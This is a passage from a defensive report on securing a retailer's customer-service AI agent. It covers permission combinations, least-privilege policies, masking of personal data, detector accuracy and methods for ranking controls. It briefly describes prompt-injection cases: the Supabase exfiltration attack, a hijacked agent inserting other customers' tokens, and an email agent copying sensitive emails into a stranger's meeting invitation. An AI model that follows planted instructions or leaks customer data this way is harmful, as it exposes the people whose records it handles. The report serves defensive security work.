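Two tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent can leak customer records by email only if it can both read the records and send email. Willison identifies three ingredients in the Supabase attack: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data back to the attacker. Removing any one of them would have stopped the attack.

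The same combination can cause harm without an attacker. The Cybersecurity Law Report describes a company whose agent handled email and meeting invitations, both ordinary tasks for an email and calendar agent. When an outside sender sent an invitation, the agent copied the contents of ten emails, including credit card numbers and a job offer, into the invitation's agenda.

An organisation can check for dangerous pairs of permissions before it deploys an agent. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analysis program checked all 28 pairs and confirmed that the policy, by forbidding six of them, prevented the agent from having both sensitive data and an external channel. The program also found that two rules conflicted, so the agent could never use its permission to delete a customer.

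Combining lookups and replies is dangerous, but the retailer cannot forbid it because answering tickets requires both. It has to limit both, so that the agent reads only the ticket author's record and writes only to that author. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools as well as individual tools, since checking only pairs can miss a dangerous chain of three.

### Tools that change after approval

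The supplier of a tool on an allowlist may change it after it has been reviewed. A lawyer interviewed by the Cybersecurity Law Report warns that tool servers can change at any time, and that an agent will start to use new tools before the company knows about them. A connector that could only read data might gain write access. Sakib and colleagues found that the wording of a tool's description can also carry an attack.

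A fairly simple remedy is for the retailer to record the exact name, description and accepted arguments of each approved tool, and have its software refuse any tool that no longer matches the record until someone reviews the change. OpenAI also recommends an emergency way to switch off a risky tool. Comparing tools with the record won't detect a supplier who changes what a tool does internally but leaves its description alone, though limits at the database and the firewall still apply.

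### Tasks with unpredictable needs

Least privilege is easiest to apply when the organisation knows in advance what a task requires. In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent can't determine which tools it needs until it has read the list. An attacker's instructions may then arrive in another email, and they will look like another task to do.

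Progent gives an agent limited permissions at first, such as finding Alice's email, and asks for more as the task develops. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes widened the agent's permissions and needed approval, so a person would have few requests to answer. When a human reviewed the initial policy and every request to widen it, attack success fell to zero. That result assumed the reviewer was attentive and understood the risks, which is optimistic because approval can quickly become a habit. An organisation can instead deny every request automatically, which was safer than approving them all, but the agent will then fail at some legitimate tasks that need more access.

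For the retailer, the typical case is a customer asking about a gift her brother ordered. The agent could pause and request access to that one order, and a clerk could check the details and grant access for five minutes. OpenAI prefers such time-limited grants to permanently extending access.

Training can reduce unnecessary requests. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model scored 34 percentage points higher than its untrained version at completing tasks safely, although both had the same written rules about least privilege. The trained model still needed more guidance on unfamiliar systems. Training is a model-based control, so it can make the enforced limits less annoying but shouldn't replace them.

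### Policies that are too tight

Every extra restriction risks blocking useful work. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent on AgentDojo, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks with no attack under way, compared with 78.4% under AGENTCAP and about 81% with no policy. Progent's generated policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls that used others. Shi and colleagues report more favourable results for Progent, which is their own system.

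AGENTCAP also lowered the completion rate for ordinary AgentDojo tasks by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4. The same loss at the retailer would send 144 tickets a day to clerks, far more than the ten assumed for the single rule about customer records. The retailer should therefore be wary of applying the cost estimate for that simple rule to a whole permission system.

*APPA* (2026) shows an even sharper trade-off. Its system stopped all 720 attacks in one benchmark and completed 64% to 77% of tasks. Comparable agents with open policies completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded.

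Part of the remedy is to help the agent recover from a refusal. APPA gives a blocked agent a plan for finishing its task in a permitted way. Without these plans, one agent completed only 35% of a set of long office tasks. No attack succeeded with or without them. A plain error message can also help if it explains which limit applied and what would justify an exception.

The retailer can find most of its overly tight rules before they affect customers by replaying a few weeks of past tickets against the proposed permissions and having a clerk read every refusal. If the clerk keeps finding gift orders, the retailer can add the approval step for gifts without changing the rest of the rule.

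## Masking the data an agent sees

Even with record-level permissions, the retailer's agent can read everything in the ticket author's record, including data it doesn't need. Data masking can hide sensitive values from the agent. For example, it might see EMAIL-7 instead of an email address and still be able to answer the ticket.

Masking limits what the agent can leak and keeps the masked values from the company that hosts the model. Xia and Park (2026) note in *SlotGuard* that a provider may keep, log or cache the text it receives even if it doesn't train on it.

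### Five ways to mask a value

The main methods differ in whether the agent can still tell that two records belong together, and in whether anyone can get the real value back. For a customer's card number, they might work like this:

| Method | What the agent sees | Do records stay linkable? | Can the real value come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | REMOVED | No | No |
| Pseudonymisation | CARD-31 | Yes, if the same card always gets the same label | Only if someone keeps a list of labels and values |
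| Reversible tokenisation | tok-8f2c | Yes, if the same card always gets the same token | Yes, through a service that guards the list |
| Format-preserving encryption | Another 16-digit number | Yes, under the same key and settings | Yes, with the key |
| Synthetic replacement | An invented card number | Only if the generator reuses the same fake | Only if someone keeps a list |

Linkable records can help to detect fraud. In the earlier example, six differently worded tickets each asked for an $80 refund for a broken lamp. If the tickets came from six accounts that all used CARD-31, the retailer could spot the pattern without showing anyone the card number, whereas redaction would hide the pattern.

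Format-preserving encryption suits older software that accepts only 16 digits. It needs no list matching masked values to the originals, but anyone who steals the key can decrypt every value. Synthetic replacement keeps text natural by using an invented name such as "Clara Holm" instead of a label such as PERSON-1. However, staff or software may mistake invented data for real data, and an invented email address might belong to a stranger.

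Linkability also weakens privacy, because someone with the masked data could follow one customer through months of tickets and work out who she is. Xia and Park's system, SlotGuard, uses a new secret key for its labels in each session, so labels from different sessions don't match. The retailer could give the agent temporary tokens and reserve permanent ones for its fraud team.

Some tools also offer hashing, which turns a value into a fixed scrambled string. Plain hashing is weak protection for phone numbers, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match.

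### One customer record in four places

Suppose a customer, Anna Berg, writes to the retailer that her lamp hasn't arrived. She asks for the courier to leave it with her neighbour, Tom Reid, and gives his phone number. Anna's record contains her name, email address, phone number, street address, date of birth, card number and orders. The retailer can mask this data in four places.

A retailer can mask card numbers in its source data. When Anna pays, the payment provider returns a token, and the retailer stores that instead of her card number. No query from any system can then return the number. This works only for values the retailer itself never needs.

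A database can mask data when the agent retrieves it. When the agent looks up Anna's record, the database returns EMAIL-7, PHONE-7 and ADDRESS-7, and leaves out her date of birth. A clerk who opens the same record sees the real contact details because the masking rule depends on which account makes the query.

Tom's details are in the ticket, so a rule about Anna's record doesn't cover them. A filter has to find them and replace them with placeholders such as PERSON-1 and PHONE-8 before the text reaches the model. It should also scan tool results, since a courier might have noted that Mr Shah at number 14 took in the parcel.

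Another filter checks the agent's reply for personal data that the earlier steps missed and that doesn't belong to Anna. The log keeps placeholders instead of real values, because otherwise it would gradually become a second customer database. An entry showing that the agent wrote to EMAIL-7 is enough for somebody reviewing its actions.

Xia and Park prefer to put masking in the software around the agent, which can mask text on its way to the model and restore the original values before a tool runs. They treat a gateway in front of the model as a last line of defence.

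### Restoring a token to send an email

The mail server can't deliver a message to EMAIL-7. A trusted service outside the model therefore has to restore the address:

1. The agent asks the email tool to send its draft to EMAIL-7.
2. The service checks that the token exists, stands for an email address and belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.
3. The service inserts Anna's real address and passes the message to the mail server.
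4. The service masks the mail server's response before the model sees it.

In *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) built this cycle into a system called TVM. In a shopping test, they skipped the last step, masking the agent's starting data but not its search results. Protected values still reached one of the two models tested in 22.67% of runs.

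The ownership check in step 2 is just as important. Suppose a hijacked agent writes a reply containing fifty customers' address tokens. A service that restored every valid token would fill in all fifty addresses, so the masking would not protect them. On Anna's ticket, the service should restore only Anna's tokens. SlotGuard makes similar checks and rejected all 64 invalid requests that its developers crafted, but it mishandled one of 24 inputs in a separate set of hard cases.

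The list of tokens and real values also becomes an attractive target, because anyone who copies it can undo the masking.

### Known fields and free text

Masking a known database field is a rule-based control. An engineer names the column, and the database masks every value in it the same way. The rule fails if a clerk types a phone number into a notes column, or if an engineer adds a new column and forgets to classify it. The retailer can find many of these gaps by inspecting the database.

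Masking free text requires a detector, which can miss sensitive data. A common choice is Microsoft Presidio, a free, open-source tool. *Hardening x402* (2026) explains that Presidio uses fixed patterns to find structured identifiers, such as email addresses and card numbers, and a language-processing model to find names. Presidio gives each detection a confidence score, but the scores are rules of thumb, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance that the detection is right.

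A detector's recall is the share of real identifiers it finds, so low recall leaves data exposed. Its precision is the share of its detections that are personal data. When precision is low, the detector also removes text that the agent may need.

A detector with high recall can still miss data when a message contains several identifiers. Suppose a ticket has five and the detector finds each with 95% probability. If misses are independent, it has a 77.4% chance (0.95^5) of finding all five and a 22.6% chance of missing at least one. If all of the retailer's 2,000 daily tickets were like this, about 450 a day would reach the model with at least one identifier unmasked. To reduce the chance of a miss to 1% per ticket, the detector would need a recall of about 99.8% for each identifier.

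Real misses are often related, since a detector that works poorly on Hindi may miss everything in a Hindi message. If the detector always missed all five identifiers together, only 5% of tickets would have a gap, but each would expose all five. If it never missed two in the same ticket, 25% of tickets would have a gap. In every case, the detector misses an average of one identifier for every four tickets.

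An identifier that masking misses reaches the model, but a stranger sees it only if the agent also puts it in the wrong reply or someone gets hold of the logs.

### How well detectors perform

The 95% in this example is optimistic for many kinds of data. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. They measured recall separately for the most sensitive types, which included health information, criminal offences and dates of birth:

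| Detector | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% |
| GLiNER, a small multilingual model | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith", while the two large language models found 78% and 84%. The test was hard for Presidio because many of the data types and languages in it fall outside Presidio's fixed patterns.

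Presidio does much better on identifiers with a regular format. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), it found every email address in two datasets with no false alarms, and it was nearly perfect on phone numbers. Its precision and recall for locations were only 52% to 62%. *PIIBench* (2026) reports an overall recall of 13% for Presidio, but it counts a detection only if the boundaries are exact and the label is correct. A phone number that Presidio masked as a tax number would count as a miss, even though the agent would not see the number.

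Low precision can be an equally serious problem. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio had recall of 75% to 78% on transcripts of maths lessons, but precision of only 23% to 25%. About three in four detections were false alarms, largely because Presidio flagged mathematical notation as identifiers. The retailer's tickets are full of order numbers and product codes, and if the detector masked those, the agent might not be able to find the parcel.

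False alarms and misses trade off against each other, so a fair comparison has to hold one of them fixed. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026), who work at Cisco, set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of identifier. On one benchmark, every detector found at least 98% of email addresses. Hsu and Berlin's own detector found 97.6% of card numbers, while those from NVIDIA and Fastino found 68.5% and 56.8%.

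If misses are independent, the figures imply that Hsu and Berlin's detector has a 12% chance of missing at least one item in a message with an email address, a phone number and a card number, compared with 46% for NVIDIA's.

Hsu and Berlin relabelled the benchmark using the same definitions they used to train their detector, which probably raised its scores. With the original labels, the same output had a recall of 24% for social security numbers, down from 92%. Many of the disputed cases were bare codes with nothing nearby to show what they were. For example, the original labels counted "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that only told somebody to bring it. The lower scores are more relevant to an organisation that would want to mask such codes.

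Large language models find more personal data than Presidio, but using one through an outside provider can expose the data that masking is meant to protect. *SurrogateShield* (2026) notes that cloud detection services receive the raw text. A smaller model on the organisation's own servers avoids this problem. In *CAPID* (2026), extra training raised a small Llama model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.48 to 0.96. The retailer's four-person team lacks the skills to train a model but could use a ready-made one. OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter for this kind of use, but expects it to be most useful as part of a larger privacy workflow.

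A filter can also miss identifying information if it checks each message separately. *CAMP* (2026) describes conversations in which several messages together identify the user, although none does alone. For example, a customer might mention her village in one message, her employer in the next and her job in a third. The retailer's filter should therefore consider the whole ticket history.

### Identifying people from masked text

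Removing every name and number doesn't make a text anonymous. If a ticket says its writer owns the only cello shop in a small town, anyone with a search engine can identify her, and an AI agent can now do the search.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify real people from 822 artificial interviews generated from public information about them. The best models identified the person in about 48% of cases with web search. Three models could identify 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using what they had learned in training.

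Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person interviewed. After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, because ordinary phrases about people's roles, projects and dates still identified them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34.2%, but several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still found the right person.

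These rates greatly overstate the risk to typical customers. Everyone in the study had posted about themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages, and the 143 interviews were ones that models could already solve. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) started with 1,250 real interviews and found a verifiable match for only 53, about 4%. After masking with Presidio, between 26 and 40 of those 53 were still identifiable, depending on the attacking model.

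Their own method, AURA, finds and rewrites details that could identify a person, which reduced the number to between zero and seven. But the rewritten interviews kept only 72% to 76% of the information a researcher might want, compared with 95.6% with Presidio. This may be a good trade for an archive of old tickets the retailer wants to share with a consultant, but it would be a poor one for a live ticket, where a missing detail could send the lamp to the wrong house.

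The retailer should therefore treat masked tickets as personal data and continue to restrict who can read them.

### How masking affects the agent's work

Masking can also make an agent perform worse. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions from 11 benchmarks, with and without pseudonyms. Most scores fell by a few percentage points, but GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a test that required models to find answers in supplied documents. The models date from 2024, so current ones may be less affected.

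Some of the damage came from careless masking. In a question about solar eclipses, the masking tool replaced the Earth and the Sun because it treated them as private locations, and the model then chose the wrong answer. Telling the model that the text was masked didn't help.

Masking methods that keep different people and places distinct reduced performance less. On a set of reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with pseudonyms, 0.58 when a general category such as "city" replaced each value, and 0.52 with redaction. *Say Something Else* (2026) found a similar pattern across seven models. Pseudonymisation preserved 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected text, while suppression preserved 86.6%.

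Agents need more than distinct labels, because their tools need real values. Li, Cai and colleagues tested TVM with two models that wrote queries for hospital records. Without protection, 95% to 98% of the queries ran, but private values reached the model in 78.5% of trials. One-way masking almost eliminated this exposure, but only 45% to 59% of queries ran. With tokens that the local software could turn back into the real values, 88% to 92% of queries ran, and private values reached the model in at most 1% of trials.

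The amount of text each token replaces also affects accuracy and privacy. When TVM replaced whole fields, it hid parts of the example queries that the model needed to copy, and one model got only 6% of final answers right. Replacing only the private value within each field raised this to 77%. But in the shopping test, the narrower replacement exposed private values in 7% to 12% of trials, compared with less than 1% when whole fields were replaced, because a model had to judge what was private.

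Xia and Park report an even larger effect in tasks involving files and code. Generic redaction reduced success to 2.5% for all four models they tested, because the agents could no longer tell one file path from another. SlotGuard keeps harmless parts of a path, such as the file type, and replaces passwords with fakes in the same format. The models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks with SlotGuard, compared with 93.5% to 100% with unmasked data. The tasks were artificial and relied heavily on paths, so redaction would probably reduce success less on support tickets.

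The loss of usefulness is hard to predict for a new task. *Tau-Eval* (2025) found that standard measures of how much a text has changed did not reliably predict how much usefulness it had lost. The retailer should replay old tickets with masking on and count how many the agent can still resolve.

### What masking cannot do

Masking doesn't stop unwanted actions. An agent that sees only ORDER-12 and CARD-31 can still refund the wrong amount to that card, so masking would hardly change the $30,000 a year that the retailer loses to wrongful refunds.

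Masking also fails when the agent needs the real value. If Anna asks whether she misspelled her email address, the agent can't tell from EMAIL-7, and it can't tell from ADDRESS-7 whether she lives on an island with no weekend deliveries.

Ordinary software can sometimes answer such questions without showing the agent the masked value. For example, a small program could check the postcode and return "no weekend delivery". Other tickets have to go to a clerk. The earlier cost estimate for masking allows for about five of these a day, and the replay would show whether that is realistic.

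The retailer also assumed that masking would cut leak losses by 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%. The 60% estimate is plausible if most of the potential harm comes from addresses and other known fields, which a database rule can mask reliably. If customers often describe illnesses or family disputes in their tickets, a figure near 40% would be safer, because detectors are less reliable on sensitive free text.

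### Why masking can still come early

Despite these limits, masking can be a good early choice because much of the work is familiar. Databases can already mask columns, and engineers who write ordinary queries can learn to use the feature. The retailer might give field masking a 4 on the earlier practicality scale. A ready-made detector for free text might get a 3, since somebody has to tune and retest it. The service that restores tokens would take more work, but the retailer can begin with fields that never need restoring, such as dates of birth.

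The same rules can also protect other systems. The retailer could use a masked view of the customer table for the sales dashboard, the engineers' test system and any agent it adds next year. A classifier trained to spot malicious support tickets would be of little use in any of these.

Delay is rarely an obstacle to masking. SlotGuard's fixed rules take a median of about 14 microseconds per agent turn, and Hsu and Berlin's detector takes about 20 milliseconds per text on a graphics processor. SlotGuard's optional language model, which looks for sensitive names that rules can't describe, takes about three-quarters of a second.

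However, easy installation can create false confidence. A manager who hears that the company has installed Presidio may assume that tickets no longer contain personal data, when the tool may have removed email addresses but left a customer's medical history. The retailer should report field masking and free-text detection separately and include the detector's measured recall.

### Leaving the field out

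The simplest way to protect a field is not to give it to the agent. The agent then has no token to misuse, and the retailer has no key or list of real values to guard. Leaving a field out also usually takes less work than masking it, because an engineer only has to remove it from the query.

Masking is worth the extra work when the agent has to pass on a value that it doesn't need to read, or to recognise that two records share one. The retailer could decide field by field:

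| Field | What the agent does with it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Nothing | Leave it out |
| Card number | Asks the payment provider to refund it | Token |
| Email address | Sends replies to it | Token |
| Street address | Passes it to the courier | Token, with the town visible |
| First name | Greets the customer | Real value |
| Order contents and status | Answers questions about them | Real values |

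The retailer can't leave out the ticket itself, so it still needs a detector for free text.

The same choice applies to data the agent sends to other companies. When Anna's agent contacts the courier, for example, the courier needs her address and the new delivery instructions, but not her order history or the rest of her complaint. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call after the agent fills in the details and before the tool runs, and trims the call to the minimum the tool needs. The system works best when each tool's description states that minimum. A single request can trigger five to 20 tool calls, so small amounts of unnecessary data can add up.

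## Combining efficacy, practicality and return into one ranking

The retailer has estimated how well its main controls work, how practical they are and what they would return. It adds two more controls so that it can compare ways of ranking controls from these estimates. A ready-made ticket classifier would cost $40,000 a year, including $24,000 of staff time spent on false alarms. A log of the agent's actions that somebody reviews every day would cost $20,000, and the retailer assumes it would cut the cost of leaks by a quarter by catching them early.

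| Control | Yearly cost | Effect if used alone | Loss avoided | ROSI | Practicality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | $40,000 | Leak losses fall 80% | $160,000 | 300% | 4 |
| Data masking | $60,000 | Leak losses fall 60% | $120,000 | 100% | 3 |
| Ticket classifier | $40,000 | Leak losses fall 35% | $70,000 | 75% | 3 |
| Daily log review | $20,000 | Leak losses fall 25% | $50,000 | 150% | 4 |
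| Refund limit | $2,000 | Refund losses fall 50% | $15,000 | 650% | 5 |

Five common methods lead to different recommendations for this list:

| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Required baseline | Apply some form of all five |
| Risk matrix | Access restriction first, the other four tied |
| Weighted score, with equal weights | Access restriction, refund limit, masking and log review tied, classifier |
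| Return per dollar | Refund limit, access restriction, log review, masking, classifier |
| Best set by net benefit | Access restriction and the refund limit, and nothing else |

### Required baselines

A required baseline is a list of controls that every organisation should apply, whatever its own estimates show. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* divides controls into three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls as written and cannot waive them. They should adopt Level 1 controls or adapt them sensibly. Level 2 controls are worth considering, especially for high-risk systems.

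The levels give a team without a security specialist somewhere to start, but Level 0 is very large. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives the level of each control in GovTech's register, and at least 45 of the 88 are Level 0. A team needs only the controls for risks it considers relevant. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that compiles research, this shortens the list to 17.

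The levels do not help to rank the retailer's five controls, because each has a close equivalent at Level 0:

| Retailer's control | Similar GovTech controls, with their levels |
|---|---|
| Access restriction | Narrow access tokens (0), minimum permissions (1), no personal data unless strictly required (2) |
| Data masking | Redact personal data in outputs (0), detect personal data in what the agent reads (1) |
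| Ticket classifier | Detect prompt injection in inputs (0) |
| Daily log review | Log the model's inputs and outputs for regular review (0), log tool calls (1) |
| Refund limit | Keep the agent's actions within set thresholds (0) |

Some of the levels are also hard to reconcile with the evidence. The framework makes injection detection compulsory, although adaptive attackers beat most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. Keeping unnecessary personal data away from the agent is only Level 2. Human approval before high-impact actions is Level 1, but a nearly identical control, human confirmation before high-impact or irreversible tool actions, is Level 0. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

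GovTech Singapore is more flexible than its definition of Level 0 suggests. Its *For Governance Teams* describes how a small organisation could adapt the compulsory logging control by saving logs to ordinary files and reviewing them weekly until it can afford a central system. This is sensible advice, but it means cost and practicality affect even the controls that an organisation is supposed to adopt as written.

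CSA advises organisations to consider all baseline controls, which apply to any agent, before those for particular capabilities, such as running code or making payments. Unlike a purely economic ranking, this order doesn't require the retailer to guess the probability of a leak. Some baseline controls also make other controls possible. For example, giving the agent its own account might avoid little loss by itself, but the database can't apply special limits to the agent without one.

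However, a team that applied the whole baseline first might spend months on general measures while the agent could still issue unlimited refunds. CSA's advice is about the order in which to consider controls, so the retailer can review the baseline in a day or two and apply the refund limit that week.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, each usually scored from 1 to 5. Many teams multiply the two scores to rank their risks. They can also rescore a risk after adding a control, which Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists as a common use of the method.

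CSA scores a prompt injection risk before and after controls for a coding agent called VibeCoder. It first gives the risk an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 3, for a score of 12. After the developers restrict the agent to an allowlist of files and tighten its permissions, CSA lowers the likelihood to 2, so the score falls to 8.

CSA leaves the impact at 4, although restricting the files should lower that too, because a hijacked agent that can open fewer files has less to leak or damage. If the impact fell to 3, the score would be 6. Keeping it at 4 is defensible if the allowed files include the most valuable ones. But a classifier that made injection less likely without limiting the damage could also score 8, so a team that scored controls this way would tend to undervalue access restriction.

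The risk scores are also ordinal, like the practicality scores. They give an order but not the distance between steps, so a fall from 12 to 8 does not mean that the risk has fallen by a third. On GovTech's impact scale, a 3 covers losses of $10,000 to $100,000, a 4 covers $100,000 to $1 million, and a 5 covers anything higher. A control that cut a loss from $900,000 to $110,000 would leave the impact score at 4, while one that cut it from $1.1 million to $900,000 would lower the score from 5 to 4.

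GovTech's scales can give two of the retailer's risks the same score, even though leaks have an expected cost of $200,000 a year and wrongful refunds only $30,000. A $2,000,000 leak has an impact of 5, and a 10% yearly chance could count as "unlikely but possible", a likelihood of 2. A $1,500 refund has an impact of 2, but wrongful refunds happen regularly, so their likelihood is 5. Both risks therefore score 10. If the team scored a year's refunds together, their impact would rise to 3 and their score to 15, which is higher than the score for leaks.

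Most of the controls also make no difference to these scores. If the retailer follows CSA and counts access restriction as a change in likelihood, the chance of a leak falls from 10% to 2% a year, which might lower the likelihood score from 2 to 1. Masking would reduce the chance to 4% and the classifier to 6.5%, and both could still score 2. Log review lowers the cost of a leak to $1.5 million, which still scores 5. Even if the refund limit halved wrongful refunds, they would still happen regularly.

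GovTech uses its scores to decide which risks need controls. Under its sample thresholds, a moderate organisation, such as an online shop, would act on a risk only if both impact and likelihood were at least 3. It would not have to address the leak, which has a likelihood of 2. Oddly, a startup with a greater appetite for risk would have to address the leak, because it would act on any risk with an impact of 5. GovTech offers these thresholds only as illustrations and tells organisations to adjust them.

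### Objections to matrices and the replies

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses the method mathematically and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, as it does with the retailer's leaks and refunds.

Cox also showed that a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one. Suppose a matrix splits yearly probability into low and high at 50%, and damage at $500,000. A 40% chance of losing $400,000 is low on both, with an expected loss of $160,000. A 60% chance of losing $100,000 gets a higher rating because its probability is high, but its expected loss is only $60,000. When more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, such errors can make a matrix "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to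 worse decisions than choosing at random. The retailer's leaks and refunds fit this pattern.

He also objects that a rating does not include the cost of a control or how much it would reduce the risk, so it is a poor basis for dividing a budget. He adds that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. For example, GovTech's likelihood scale gives a 5 to events that need only basic access, such as ordinary user input. Because anyone can send the retailer a ticket, a security analyst could give the leak a likelihood of 5, even though a colleague, thinking of the 10% estimate, gave it a 2 on the same scale.

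Cox concluded that organisations should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems, including the neglect of uncertainty, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

Many practitioners still find matrices useful. Talbot (2018) argues that they keep a workshop on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He says the findings of critics such as Cox are mostly valid within the scope of their studies, but that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs does not show how people use one in practice.

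*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) applies a hazard analysis method to electric aircraft that take off vertically. It acknowledges the weaknesses of traditional matrices but keeps an adapted one because people find the format easy to understand and discuss.

These are good reasons to draw a matrix in a meeting, but they do not justify multiplying the scores or using them to rank controls. A matrix is useful if it gets the retailer's engineers and support staff to discuss why they disagree about the likelihood of a leak. They can then write down a probability and use that in the ranking.

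### Weighted scores

A weighted score is an average of several scores in which some count more than others. The retailer could score efficacy by the share of its total expected loss that a control avoids, use its existing practicality scores, and convert the ROSI figures to a scale from 1 to 5. The last three columns show the results with equal weights, with 60% of the weight on efficacy, and with 10% on efficacy. In the last two cases, practicality and ROSI split the remaining weight equally.

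| Control | Efficacy | Practicality | Return | Equal weights | 60% efficacy | 10% efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Refund limit | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Data masking | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Daily log review | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Ticket classifier | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The refund limit ranks first with one set of weights and ties for last with another. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) says that both scores and weights can be highly subjective. It also cites Hubbard, a critic of such methods, who warns that organisations should use them with caution even though many standards endorse them.

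An average also lets a strength on one criterion make up for a serious weakness on another. The prompt instruction not to reveal other customers' details, for example, scores 1 for efficacy but could score 5 for both practicality and return. With equal weights, it averages 3.7, well above masking. Averaging also counts efficacy twice, since a control's return already depends on how much loss it avoids.

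The practicality score works better as a minimum. The retailer could set aside any control that scores below 3 until it has the skills or tools to apply it, and rank the rest by money. On the earlier scores, this would set aside the custom classifier and the cryptographic identity scheme and keep the five controls on the current list. If a control meets the minimum, its cost estimate should cover any remaining difficulty, such as extra hours of maintenance.

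### Return per dollar

Ranking by ROSI puts the refund limit first, followed by access restriction, log review, masking and the classifier. The order is easy to explain to a finance director, but buying controls in that order can waste much of a small budget.

Suppose the retailer has $40,000 a year to spend. It buys the refund limit first, which leaves $38,000. It can no longer afford access restriction, so it moves down the list and buys log review. Together the two controls avoid $65,000 a year in losses. If the retailer had bought access restriction alone, it would have avoided $160,000.

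More generally, returns cannot be added together when controls reduce the same losses. The separate savings in the first table add up to $415,000 a year, but the total expected loss is only $230,000.

With access restriction in place, the annual loss expectancy for leaks falls from $200,000 to $40,000. Masking then saves 60% of that $40,000, or $24,000, but still costs $60,000, so its ROSI is −60%. If masking is applied first, it leaves $80,000 of expected leak losses. Access restriction then saves 80% of that, or $64,000, and costs $40,000.

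| Control | ROSI if applied first | ROSI if applied second |
|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | 300% | 60% |
| Data masking | 100% | −60% |

Access restriction is therefore worth buying even if the retailer already has masking, but masking is hard to justify on these figures once access restriction is in place. After buying each control, the retailer should recalculate the returns on the rest.

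The result depends on the leak probability. If *p* is the yearly probability of a leak, masking as the second control saves *p* × $2,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.6. This equals its $60,000 cost when *p* is 25%, so masking would pay for itself only if leaks were at least two and a half times as likely as the retailer's estimate of 10%. Masking would also break even at 10% if access restriction prevented only half of leak losses instead of 80%.

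The ranges from the earlier simulation give similar results. Masking pays for itself in 58% of cases when used alone, but in only about 12% when access restriction is already in place. Access restriction pays for itself in 69% of cases when used alone and in about 51% when added after masking.

### When the reductions do not multiply

These calculations assume that the reductions multiply, so that masking removes 60% of leak losses when used alone and 60% of whatever losses remain after access restriction. That would be true if masking stopped the leaks that get past access restriction as easily as any others.

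The two controls may overlap more than this, because both depend on the help-desk software identifying the customer correctly. If it attaches the wrong customer number to a ticket, the database returns the wrong person's record, and the service that restores masked values accepts that person's tokens. The agent can then send a stranger's address despite both controls. If masking stopped only leaks that access restriction already stopped, adding it second would save nothing, and its ROSI would be −100%.

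They may also complement each other. In the Supabase attack described earlier, the coding assistant used an administrative account that bypassed row-level permissions. If a similar mistake exposed the retailer's whole customer table, masking could still hide the card numbers and addresses, provided it applied to the administrative account.

Even in the best case, masking could save at most the $40,000 that access restriction leaves, so its ROSI would be no higher than −33%. If access restriction were added second, it would save between $40,000 and $80,000, for a ROSI between 0% and 100%. At the central estimates, masking therefore does not pay for itself after access restriction, however much the two overlap. Changing the overlap assumption would change the −60% figure but not the order of the two controls.

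### Choosing the best set within a budget

The retailer can avoid these problems by comparing whole sets of controls. Five controls make only 32 possible sets, including the empty one, so a spreadsheet can calculate the cost and the avoided loss for each. If the reductions multiply, these sets avoid the most loss at four budgets:

| Yearly budget | Best set | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
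| $40,000 | Access restriction | $160,000 | $120,000 |
| $42,000 | Access restriction, refund limit | $175,000 | $133,000 |
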